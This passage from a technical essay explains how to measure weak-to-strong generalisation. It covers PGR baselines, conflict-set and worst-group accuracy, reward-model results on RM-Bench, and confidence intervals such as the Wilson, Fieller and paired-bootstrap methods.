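| Student before training as floor | 0.66 | 0.52 |

To find the student's initial accuracy, Goel and colleagues trained a small classification layer on top of the pretrained model. Zero-shot prompting, or asking the model the question without any examples, needs no training. Burns and colleagues tested zero-shot prompts and prompts with five correctly labelled examples on seven language tasks. Both methods did poorly with most model sizes but improved sharply with the largest. For those models, five examples were often about as good as fine-tuning on true labels.

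Burns and colleagues also prompted students with examples the supervisor had labelled. For the largest students, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still. A high PGR on tasks where prompting works this well may therefore mean only that the model could already do them. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning when a task appeared in some form in the pretraining data, so a zero-shot floor may be unusually high on familiar benchmarks. But a badly worded prompt makes the floor too low.

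When the labels contain a planted bias, the zero-shot result also helps to show where the student's errors came from. Suppose the student model in the running example gets 810 agreement items and 80 conflict items right when simply prompted, for an accuracy of 89%. After training, Student A gets 90 more agreement items right but loses all 80 conflict items, so its overall accuracy rises by one point even though it learned the bias from the labels. Student B loses 10 agreement items and no conflict items. With 89% as the floor, A's PGR is 0.17 and B's is −0.17, so the student that copied the cue still scores higher overall. On the conflict set, the raw counts are more informative than PGR, which would require dividing by zero because the zero-shot floor and the ceiling are both 80%.

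Probes need a different kind of baseline, because a probe may score well without having learned anything. Some methods for training probes without labels find a direction in the model's activations but not which end of it means "true". Researchers settle this with a few labelled examples, reversing the probe if its AUROC is below 0.5, so a useless probe with an AUROC of 0.35 becomes one with 0.65. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested probes with random weights, which they reversed in the same way on Alice's easy questions and then applied to Bob's hard ones. They drew ten million to see how often chance alone produces a given score, and concluded that reasonably good random probes were somewhat common. A method has to beat this distribution, not just 0.5, before its score is much evidence that the method works.

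### When floor and ceiling nearly coincide

To calculate PGR, Mallen and colleagues used a probe trained on Bob's false labels as the floor and one trained on true labels in Alice's prompts as the ceiling. They used probes rather than the language models' own answers because the models might not have fully learned to treat the two names differently, though both gave similar results. The table shows five of the 11 datasets on which they compared nine ways of training probes. The last column is the PGR of a probe with an AUROC of 0.5, calculated from the rounded floor and ceiling.

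| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | PGR of the best method overall | Range over nine methods | PGR at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −1.03 | −8.43 to −0.93 | about −10 |
| Authors | 0.64 | 0.64 | −2.76 | −23.80 to 5.38 | not calculable |
| Hemisphere | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.09 to 0.92 | −0.09 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 to 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
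| All 11 datasets | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.75 | −0.09 |

The best method overall was logistic regression, a linear classifier, on pairs of prompts ending in "true" and "false". Its PGR was −1.03 on capitals and 0.92 on hemispheres, but it ranked the statements about equally well in both datasets. Converting the PGRs back to AUROC gives about 0.89 − 1.03 × 0.04 = 0.85 for capitals and 0.53 + 0.92 × 0.34 = 0.84 for hemispheres. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before taking the ratio, so the two extreme datasets do not distort the method's average PGR of 0.75.

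On authors, the floor and ceiling are equal to two decimal places, so the gap between them must be less than 0.01. If the gap were 0.006, a probe at chance, 0.14 below the floor, would have a PGR of about −23, and a PGR of 5.38 would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.67. The whole range of PGRs from −23.80 to 5.38 could therefore come from probes with AUROCs between chance and slightly above the ceiling.

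Mallen and colleagues attribute the small gaps to false labels that the models found hard to learn. The baselines also differ between the two datasets. Both scores are high on capitals, where even a probe trained on Bob's labels ranks the statements well. His rule is that the capital is the most populous city in the region, which is often true, so there is little bias to overcome. On authors, both scores are low because even a probe trained on true labels did poorly on the hard questions, which leaves little knowledge to recover. PGR is therefore uninformative on both datasets.

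The problem with subtraction and squaring is instead that their floors are well below 0.5, because a probe that follows Bob's rule tends to rank false statements above true ones. Rising from the floor to chance therefore counts as recovery, and random guessing gets a PGR of 0.43 on squaring. If the floor were 0.5, the best method's PGR would fall from 0.75 to about 0.56 on squaring and from 0.49 to about 0.32 on subtraction.

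If the ceiling falls below the floor, PGR reverses the order of the students. The ceiling fell below the floor when Le and colleagues trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic Helpful. The supervisor scored 59.43% and the source ceiling 58.40%, a gap of −1.03 points. The worst student scored 56.82%, which gives a PGR of 2.53, and the best scored 67.63%, which gives −7.96. When the test and training datasets differ, Le and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the gain over the supervisor in points.

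### Reporting the baselines

A paper that uses PGR should report the supervisor's, student's and ceiling model's scores for each task, along with the student's accuracy before training, not only the ratio. Readers can then spot a small or negative gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and recalculate the result with another baseline. For the ceiling, the paper should state how many true labels the model learned from, which dataset they came from, and whether the training examples, method and any extra steps matched the student's. For the floor, it should state how the supervisor was made, since a small model fine-tuned on the task and a ready-made chat model are different baselines.

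When the planted bias is known, the paper should also give every baseline's conflict accuracy. In the running example, one main baseline is the supervisor, which scored 75% overall and 0% on the 100 conflict items. The other is the student model trained in the same way on true labels for the same examples, which scored 95% overall and 80% on the conflict items.

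## When the measures rank the same methods differently

Students A, B and C now have scores on all the main measures, using the original test set with its conflict rate of 10%.

| | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| PGR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Agreement with the cue rule, conflict set (lower is better) | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 80% | 50% |

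Accuracy and PGR put Student B last, while the other two measures put it first. The table contains only two different rankings. PGR ranks the students in the same order as accuracy because all three share a supervisor and a ceiling. Worst-group accuracy here equals conflict accuracy, which is 100% minus agreement with the cue rule.

### How the conflict rate decides the order

Compared with Student A, Student B is less accurate on the agreement set and much more accurate on the conflict set. Which of them has the higher overall accuracy depends on the conflict rate, *c*:

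accuracy of A = 1 − *c*

accuracy of B = (8/9) × (1 − *c*) + 0.8*c*

B overtakes A when its advantage on the conflict items outweighs its disadvantage on the agreement items:

0.8*c* > (1 − *c*) / 9

Multiplying both sides by 9 gives 7.2*c* > 1 − *c*, so *c* must be above 1/8.2, or about 12.2%. The test set's value of *c* is only just below this. Replacing 25 of its 900 agreement items with conflict items would put B ahead, 87.8% to 87.5%.

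By the same calculation, C overtakes A at 8.2% and B overtakes C at 18.2%. The three students can therefore rank in four different orders without changing any of their answers.

| Conflict rate of the test set | Order by accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 8.2% | A, C, B |
| 8.2% to 12.2% | C, A, B |
| 12.2% to 18.2% | C, B, A |
| Above 18.2% | B, C, A |

PGR changes more than accuracy because the supervisor's and ceiling model's scores also change. The next table compares the original test set with one in which half the items are conflicts, holding each model's accuracy on conflict and non-conflict items fixed.

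| Model | Accuracy, 10% conflicts | Accuracy, 50% conflicts | PGR, 10% conflicts | PGR, 50% conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 75% | 41.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 90% | 50.0% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Student B | 88% | 84.4% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Student C | 91% | 72.8% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Ceiling | 95% | 88.3% | 1 | 1 |

On the balanced test set, Student A's PGR falls from 0.75 to 0.18 and Student B's rises from 0.65 to 0.92, although neither model has changed. Conflict items account for 40% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on the original test set and 86% on the balanced one. An average score depends on both the mix of test examples and what the student learned.

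Published averages for Waterbirds differ in the same way. Liu and colleagues test on a version of Waterbirds with 451 images in each of the four groups, so half the images are exceptions to the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights the groups by their size in the training data, where exceptions make up 5%. If A, B and C were bird classifiers and kept their accuracies on the two kinds of image, Liu and colleagues' average would rank them B, C, A, and the weighted average would rank them A, C, B.

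### When accuracy and PGR disagree

Accuracy and PGR can also rank students differently if the students have different supervisors. Li and Cai constructed two situations, each with two supervisors. The first supervisor has a squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, while the second supervisor has 11.25 and its student 8.25. The same student trained on true labels would have an error of 1.

When PGR is calculated from error instead of accuracy, it is (3.25 − 4.25) / (3.25 − 1) = −0.44 for the first student and (11.25 − 8.25) / (11.25 − 1) = 0.29 for the second. The second student has the higher PGR, although its error is almost twice as large. Li and Cai point out that beating the supervisor and matching a student trained on true labels are separate benchmarks, and success on one does not imply success on the other. The students' own errors are the better comparison for choosing a model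 to use, but PGR may still be useful for studying how students improve on their supervisors.

### Weak supervisors and misleading cues

Liu and colleagues measured both average and worst-group accuracy in weak-to-strong training. They used four image datasets, each with a cue that is usually right in the original training set:

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Exceptions in original training set |
|---|---|---|---|
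| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background typical of the class | 0% |

Five pretrained image models formed ten possible supervisor-student pairs. The researchers trained only the final layer of each model and varied the share of exceptions separately in the supervisor's data and the student's.

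In their mathematical model, the student's gain tends to shrink as the share of exceptions in the supervisor's data moves away from the share in the student's. With enough labels, noise in the supervisor's training data affects the student no more than it affects the supervisor, but a difference between the shares can outweigh this advantage. For example, if exceptions make up 40% of the supervisor's data but 10% of the student's, the student can do worse than the supervisor no matter how many labels it gets.

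The experiments mostly followed this pattern. With a supervisor trained on balanced data, the student's gain rose as its own data became more balanced in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. With a supervisor trained on biased data, the gain fell in 32 of 40. Worst-group accuracy, which is not defined for ImageNet-9, moved in the same direction as the gain in 29 of 30 combinations with the balanced supervisor and 22 of 30 with the biased one. The two measures agree here partly because half the test images are exceptions, so exceptions affect the average far more than they would in the original training mix.

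The measures differ more on the method Liu and colleagues propose, which adds a second round of training on the examples the student is most confident about. The table shows the improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, as a percentage of the earlier score.

| Dataset | Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mean of both settings | 7.02% | 21.14% |
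| | Balanced for supervisor, biased for student | 6.32% | 10.12% |
| | Biased for supervisor, balanced for student | 7.72% | 32.15% |
| BFFHQ | Mean of both settings | 4.32% | 3.81% |
| | Balanced for supervisor, biased for student | 5.52% | 4.06% |
| | Biased for supervisor, balanced for student | 3.12% | 3.57% |
| BG-COCO | Mean of both settings | 7.50% | 7.73% |
| | Balanced for supervisor, biased for student | 10.51% | 11.76% |
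| | Biased for supervisor, balanced for student | 4.50% | 3.71% |

Average accuracy improved most on ImageNet-9, by 11.73%, but that dataset has no worst-group score. Among the three datasets in the table, average accuracy improved most on BG-COCO, and worst-group accuracy improved most on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy improved about three times as much as average accuracy. Most of that difference comes from the setting with a biased supervisor.

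On BFFHQ and BG-COCO, the two percentages are similar, but they are relative to different starting scores. A 5% improvement adds 4 points to a score of 80% but only 2.5 points to a score of 50%. Worst-group accuracy starts lower than average accuracy, so the worst group probably gained fewer points than the average on these datasets. The method made the students more accurate, but there is little sign that it narrowed the difference between groups.

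Liu and colleagues also tested the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues on Waterbirds and reported how far it fell short of their own method. Subtracting these shortfalls from the percentages in the table gives the improvement from the confidence loss. With a biased supervisor, the confidence loss improved average accuracy by 1.8% and worst-group accuracy by 28.7%, while the second round of training improved them by 7.7% and 32.2%. The second round therefore looks about four times as effective when judged by average accuracy, but only slightly more effective when judged by worst-group accuracy.

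Two methods can even tie on average accuracy. On the standard version of Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports an average accuracy of 90.7% for both ordinary training and CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the training examples with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 64.9% for ordinary training and 73.1% for CVaR DRO, although the CVaR DRO figure has a wide margin of ±7.1 points.

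### Three reward models and three winners

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this with pairs of a better and a worse response, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each style of the better response with each style of the worse one gives nine versions of every comparison. In the three "Easy" versions, the better response has the richer style, so these form an agreement set. In the three "Hard" versions, the worse response has the richer style, so these form a conflict set. In the three "Normal" versions, the styles match.

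In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on preference data in which length and formatting help predict the preferred response. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained again. One version used three losses, for Easy, Normal and Hard. Another used 15, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas. The scores are averages over five training runs.

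| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

Each model comes first on one of the last three measures. The model with 15 losses has the best RM-Bench average but the worst score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark with different prompts. The model with three losses is best on the conflict set but last on the RM-Bench average, although it trails the original there by about the size of the statistical error.

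That average barely moved because a gain of 14.2 points on Hard comparisons cancelled a loss of 14.0 points on Easy ones. In mathematics, reweighting moved the average only from 56.9% to 57.0%, while Hard accuracy rose from 21.4% to 35.2%. *RightDiff* (2026), which proposes another way to train reward models, follows the benchmark's official scoring and averages over the three levels in each subject. Readers who see only such averages can't tell when accuracy has shifted between levels in this way.

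As with the three students, the best model depends on the conflict rate. On a test set of only Easy and Hard comparisons, the original model would be the most accurate when up to 35% are Hard, the model with 15 losses when 35% to 68% are Hard, and the model with three losses above 68%. Wang and colleagues cite a count of open preference datasets in which people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs. If length were the only cue, the conflict rate would be around 40%, and the model with 15 losses would be the most accurate.

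Conflict accuracy and worst-group accuracy can also rank methods differently. On safety prompts that a model should answer, reweighting with three losses raised Hard accuracy from 74.9% to 89.1% but lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%. Conflict accuracy, which is the Hard score, therefore rose by 14 points, while worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the three scores, fell by 23. On these prompts, the better response is usually a full answer and the worse one a short refusal, so a model that has learned to penalise length will favour refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment.

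### Reversals hidden in pooled test sets

Wang and colleagues knew which cue to look for, but in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for reversals without specifying one. For each of several datasets, they trained several hundred to 4,200 models and tested them on data from a new source, such as another hospital. They then searched for a subset of the new data on which the models that did best on familiar data did worst.

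Across models, accuracy on chest X-rays from familiar hospitals had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on X-rays from a new hospital. But on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, the correlation was −0.60. Choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data would therefore tend to raise accuracy on the new hospital as a whole but lower it on that subset, which is 77% of the images. Similar subsets made up about half of a dataset of online comments but 6% of PACS, a dataset of objects in different artistic styles.

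A search for negative correlations could find them by chance, so the researchers used separate models for the search and the final test. They also compared other subsets of the same size. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets but was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The results are good evidence that the ranking of models changes within the pooled test set, but weaker evidence about why, because finding a subset does not identify the feature that misled the models.

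Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the objection that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the whole test set. They reply that some correlations, such as those between occupation and gender, may be common in both training and test data. A model that relies on them will score well overall but still fail the people who don't fit the pattern.

### When average accuracy is the right target

The objection is stronger when the test set has the same mix of examples as real use. If one in ten real items is a conflict item, Student C will give 910 correct answers per thousand and Student B 880. An operator who cares equally about every mistake should choose C, even though B follows the intended task more closely on conflict items.

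*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious only if it adds information about the answer during training but not in deployment, so a cue that still adds information in deployment counts as ordinary evidence. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), which argues for using unstable features, cites the standard result that no classifier is more accurate than one that always picks the most probable answer given its inputs. Ignoring an informative cue can therefore reduce accuracy.

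But a cue is useful only if the rest of the input leaves some doubt about the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) considers tasks in which the intended feature completely determines the label. The best predictor is then the same at every conflict rate and doesn't need the cue, yet models trained in the usual way still rely on it. If the content of each item in the running example determines the answer, a student that had fully learned the task would get every item right on any test set. In that case, A beats B on the agreement set only because B makes mistakes there, and neither student has fully learned the task.

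Choosing by the average also requires knowing the mix of cases in use. Student B overtakes A at a conflict rate of 12.2% and C at 18.2%, so a modest error in an estimate of 10% could reverse the choice. Testing on data from a new source doesn't necessarily help. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions that a change in the data must meet to reveal reliance on a cue, and concluded that most leading test sets for this kind of robustness probably do not meet them.

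Mistakes may also differ in cost. On the original test set, Student A makes 100 mistakes, all on conflict items. B makes 100 on agreement items and 20 on conflict items, and C makes 40 and 50. If a mistake on a conflict item costs *k* times as much as one on an agreement item, the total costs are

A: 100*k*

B: 100 + 20*k*

C: 40 + 50*k*

C is the best choice if all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake on a conflict item is *k* times as bad as any other mistake, B is better than A when *k* is above 1.25 and better than C when *k* is above 2. An operator who puts *k* above 2 should therefore prefer B, although it has the lowest accuracy, even if the test set matches real use exactly.

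## Errors from small evaluation sets

The comparison between Students B and C depends heavily on their answers to 100 conflict items, and another 100 items might have given different scores. Conflict items are usually scarce, because a cue that a model would benefit from copying is right most of the time. The running example has a conflict rate of 10%, so a test set of 1,000 items contains 100 conflict items. At a rate of 1%, the test set would need 10,000 items to contain as many.

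### Intervals for conflict accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. A student's true accuracy is its accuracy on that population, and its test score is an estimate. If a student gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the typical error of the estimate, or *standard error*, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

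A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For Student B's conflict accuracy of 80% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the interval is 80% ± 7.8 points, or about 72% to 88%. Student B's overall accuracy of 88% on 1,000 items has an interval of only ±2.0 points. Even a large test set therefore gives an imprecise estimate of the bias if it contains few conflict items.

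Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many items. The smallest Waterbirds test groups have 642 images each, according to *ExMap*, so a score of 80% on one of them has an interval of ±3.1 points. The validation set, which researchers use to choose between models, is smaller. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 133 images in each of the validation set's smallest groups, which gives ±6.8 points at the same score. Groups that combine several attributes can be smaller still. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a diabetes dataset in which almost half the groups have fewer than 25 members. At a score of 80%, a group of 25 would have an interval of ±16 points.

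This simple interval fails near 0% and 100%, where students that completely copy or completely avoid a bias tend to score. Student A gets none of the 100 conflict items right, so its estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 100 items are too few to establish that the student would never get one right. At 98%, the interval would run from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%.

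The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of the observed one. It contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed score. For a score of 0 out of 100, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which

*p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 100)

Student A's interval is 0% to 3.7%. The Wilson interval is 93.0% to 99.4% for a score of 98%, and 71.1% to 86.7% for Student B's score of 80%.

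Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these intervals on simulated tests whose true accuracies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple interval for large samples. With 100 items, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to the intended rate even with very few items, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score, after simulations with 15 to 100 items.

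All these intervals assume that items are independent, but conflict items often come in related sets, such as the three Hard versions of each RM-Bench comparison, which differ only in style. If each set has *m* items and the student's results on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 25 sets of four items and a correlation of 0.5, Student B's standard error rises from 4.0 to 6.3 points. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

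The intervals also rely on the held-out truth being correct, which is doubtful if a language model supplied it. In Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong scores, closer agreement between a model judge and human raters reduced false positives but did not eliminate them. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects for the judge's errors. People label a random sample of the items, and the researcher uses the judge's average error on that sample to adjust the judge's average score over the whole set. The result can also be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, then 100 human labels among 1,000 judged items give about the same precision as 156 human labels without a judge.

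### The lowest of several noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because the group with the lowest score is often one with an unlucky sample of items. Suppose a student's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test items. Every group's score has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of four independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is

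80 − 1.03 × 4 ≈ 76%

With 64 such groups, the minimum would be about 70%. With the group sizes of Waterbirds and a true accuracy of 80% on every group, the minimum would be a little over one point too low on the test set and nearly three points too low on the validation set.

The error is largest when the groups' true accuracies are similar. If one group is clearly the worst, it almost always has the lowest score, and that score is right on average. For Student B, whose accuracy is 89% on agreement items and 80% on conflict items, the expected error is less than a tenth of a point. Using the minimum therefore penalises methods that make the groups more equal. Suppose one method has a true accuracy of 80% on all four groups of 100 items, and another has 78% on one group and 95% on the rest. The first has the higher true worst-group accuracy, but its expected lowest score is 76%, compared with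 78% for the second.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the difference between the best and worst groups, and found that sampling noise inflates all of them. They did not study the lowest group score alone, but noise that lowers it also widens that difference.

The *bootstrap*, a common way to measure uncertainty, draws many new samples from the existing test items, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each. Lum and colleagues show that a simple bootstrap makes this problem worse, because it adds the noise of resampling to the noise already in the data. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people and set the true accuracy to 80% in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 simulations, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals for the usual variance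 estimate contained zero. Intervals that corrected for both sources of noise contained it 99.7% of the time.

The same thing happens to the minimum. In the example with four equal groups, resampling roughly doubles the variance of each group's score, so the average bootstrap minimum is about 74%, even further from the true 80%. Evaluators can instead find the worst group on half the test items and measure its accuracy on the other half. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen group, but that group may not have the lowest true accuracy. The interval is also wider because the estimate uses fewer items. Another option is to report every group's accuracy, size and interval.

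### The standard error of PGR

PGR combines three noisy scores. Write *R* for PGR and *D* for the ceiling minus the floor. To find how an error in each score affects *R*, differentiate the formula for PGR with respect to each score in turn. The slopes are 1/*D* for the student, −(1 − *R*)/*D* for the supervisor and −*R*/*D* for the ceiling model. If the three errors are small and independent, each contributes its variance multiplied by the square of its slope:

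variance of *R* ≈ [σ_s² + (1 − *R*)²σ_w² + *R*²σ_c²] / *D*²

where σ_s, σ_w and σ_c are the standard errors of the student's, supervisor's and ceiling model's scores. When *R* is near 1, errors in the supervisor's score matter little, because they change the numerator and denominator by almost the same amount. Errors in the ceiling matter little when *R* is near 0.

For Student A, *R* is 0.75 and *D* is 0.20. If each accuracy comes from a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard errors are 0.0095 for the student, 0.0137 for the supervisor and 0.0069 for the ceiling model. The formula then gives PGR a standard error of 0.057 and a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.86. An error of about one point in accuracy becomes an error of about six points in PGR, mostly because the formula divides by a gap of 0.20.

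Dividing by the gap between floor and ceiling amplifies noise less on the conflict set, because the gap there is four times as wide as the overall gap. Student C's conflict-set PGR is 0.625, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 80%. With 100 items per score, its standard error is 0.07, only slightly larger than that of overall PGR with ten times as many items, even though the individual scores are much noisier.

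### Small gaps and Fieller intervals

The formula approximates PGR as a linear function of each score, which works when the gap is many times larger than its standard error. When the gap is small, sampling error can bring the denominator close to zero or make it negative, and PGR can then take almost any value.

A method devised by the statistician E. C. Fieller avoids dividing by the gap. For each possible PGR, *r*, it calculates

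(student − supervisor) − *r* × (ceiling − supervisor)

If *r* is the true PGR, this quantity should be zero, apart from noise. The 95% Fieller interval contains every *r* for which the quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The table compares this interval with the one from the variance formula for three students that all have a PGR of 0.75, with each score measured on a separate set of 1,000 items.

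| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Standard error of PGR | Interval from the variance formula | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 95% | 0.06 | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| 91% | 94% | 95% | 0.23 | 0.29 to 1.21 | 0.25 to 1.36 |
| 93% | 94.5% | 95% | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.64 | every possible value |

The two methods agree when the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is 20 points, which is 13 times its standard error. At 4 points, or 3.5 standard errors, the Fieller interval is wider and extends further upwards. At 2 points, the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, so the data can't rule out a gap of zero, and any finite interval for PGR would be misleading. A reasonable rule is to use Fieller intervals when the gap is less than about five standard errors, and to report the gain in points when the interval is unbounded.

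### Models tested on the same items

Experimenters usually test the supervisor, student and ceiling model on the same items, so the three errors are not independent. If a sample contains many easy items, all three scores rise, and much of the error cancels. The variance formula for independent scores is still useful to readers who have only the published accuracies.

An experimenter who has the individual answers can allow for this with a *paired bootstrap*. Each round draws 1,000 items from the test set with replacement, keeps all three models' answers to every item drawn, and recalculates the three accuracies and PGR. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the PGRs form the interval. Resampling each model's answers separately would mean the models were no longer compared on the same items, which usually makes the interval too wide. The paired method also works for a PGR calculated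 from AUROC, which is not a simple average over items and so has no binomial standard error.

The benefit for Student A is moderate. If the ceiling model's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, then on average 5 of the ceiling model's 30 mistakes on the agreement set will be among the 150 items the supervisor gets wrong there. With that overlap, the standard error of Student A's PGR falls from 0.057 to about 0.043, and its interval narrows to 0.67–0.83.

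Pairing also matters when comparing two students. Miller recommends subtracting one student's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Of the 1,000 items, 100 are answered correctly only by Student A and 80 only by Student B. A's lead in accuracy is therefore 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.3 and an interval of −0.6 to 4.6 points. Since both students have the same floor and ceiling, A's lead in PGR is equally uncertain. These results don't establish that A is more accurate overall, but B is clearly better at handling conflicts, scoring 80% on the 100 conflict items while A scores 0%.

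The bootstrap's reliability depends on the number of items. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for complicated estimates, which would include PGR. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In Arawjo's simulations, the intervals were too narrow in almost every case. For paired right-or-wrong answers, no bootstrap method produced intervals that contained the true difference often enough, even at 100 items. A paired bootstrap is therefore reasonable for PGR on a test set of 1,000 items but risky on a conflict set of 100 or fewer.

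Two methods work better for the difference between two students' conflict accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for both students answering the same items. Arawjo found that the simpler Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. This interval adds one imaginary item that only the first student gets right and one that only the second gets right, then uses the ordinary formula for paired differences. Suppose only Student B is right on 40 of the 100 conflict items, and only Student C is right on 10. The Bonett-Price interval for B's lead is about 17 to 42 points.

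### Averaging PGR over datasets

When an experiment covers several datasets, researchers can calculate PGR for each one and average the results (a mean of ratios), or average the scores first and calculate PGR once (a ratio of means). Suppose a student gains 15 points on a dataset with a 20-point gap and loses 1 point on another with a 2-point gap. Its PGRs are 0.75 and −0.50, so the mean of ratios is 0.125. The ratio of means is 14/22, or 0.64.

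Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before dividing, to reduce the sampling noise in the floor and ceiling that the division would magnify. The extreme PGRs on two of their datasets show how much this matters. The table compares their published averages with the mean and median of the 11 PGRs they report for each method. "Difference in means" is a probe that points from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

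| Probe | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios | Median of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of prompts | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.54 | −1.46 | 0.52 |

Difference in means would have scored best of the three under the mean of ratios, almost entirely because of its PGR of 5.38 on the "authors" dataset. The median gives almost the same results as the ratio of means.

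The ratio of means is equivalent to an average of the PGRs weighted by each dataset's gap, so a dataset with a gap of 20 points counts ten times as much as one with a gap of 2. This weighting is appropriate for estimating the share of the total gap that a method recovers. Its drawback is that a consistent failure on datasets with small gaps would barely affect the result.

### Variation between training runs

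All the intervals so far describe how the same trained models might score on different test items. They don't account for variation from retraining the models. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so a student trained with a different seed can generalise differently.

The difference can be much larger on conflict items than on ordinary ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary MultiNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of labels.

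They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor". On examples where the rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the models, compared with 50% for guessing. When the second sentence simply swapped the subject and object, the range was 0% to 66%. An experimenter who trained only one model could have reported almost any conflict accuracy in these ranges, with a narrow interval around it.

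Results from different seeds can also fall into separate clusters, as they did for the probes of Farquhar and colleagues. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects are the same, using five seeds that changed only the order of the data. For the two best model types, most runs scored well on three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three. With so few runs, it is better to report every score.

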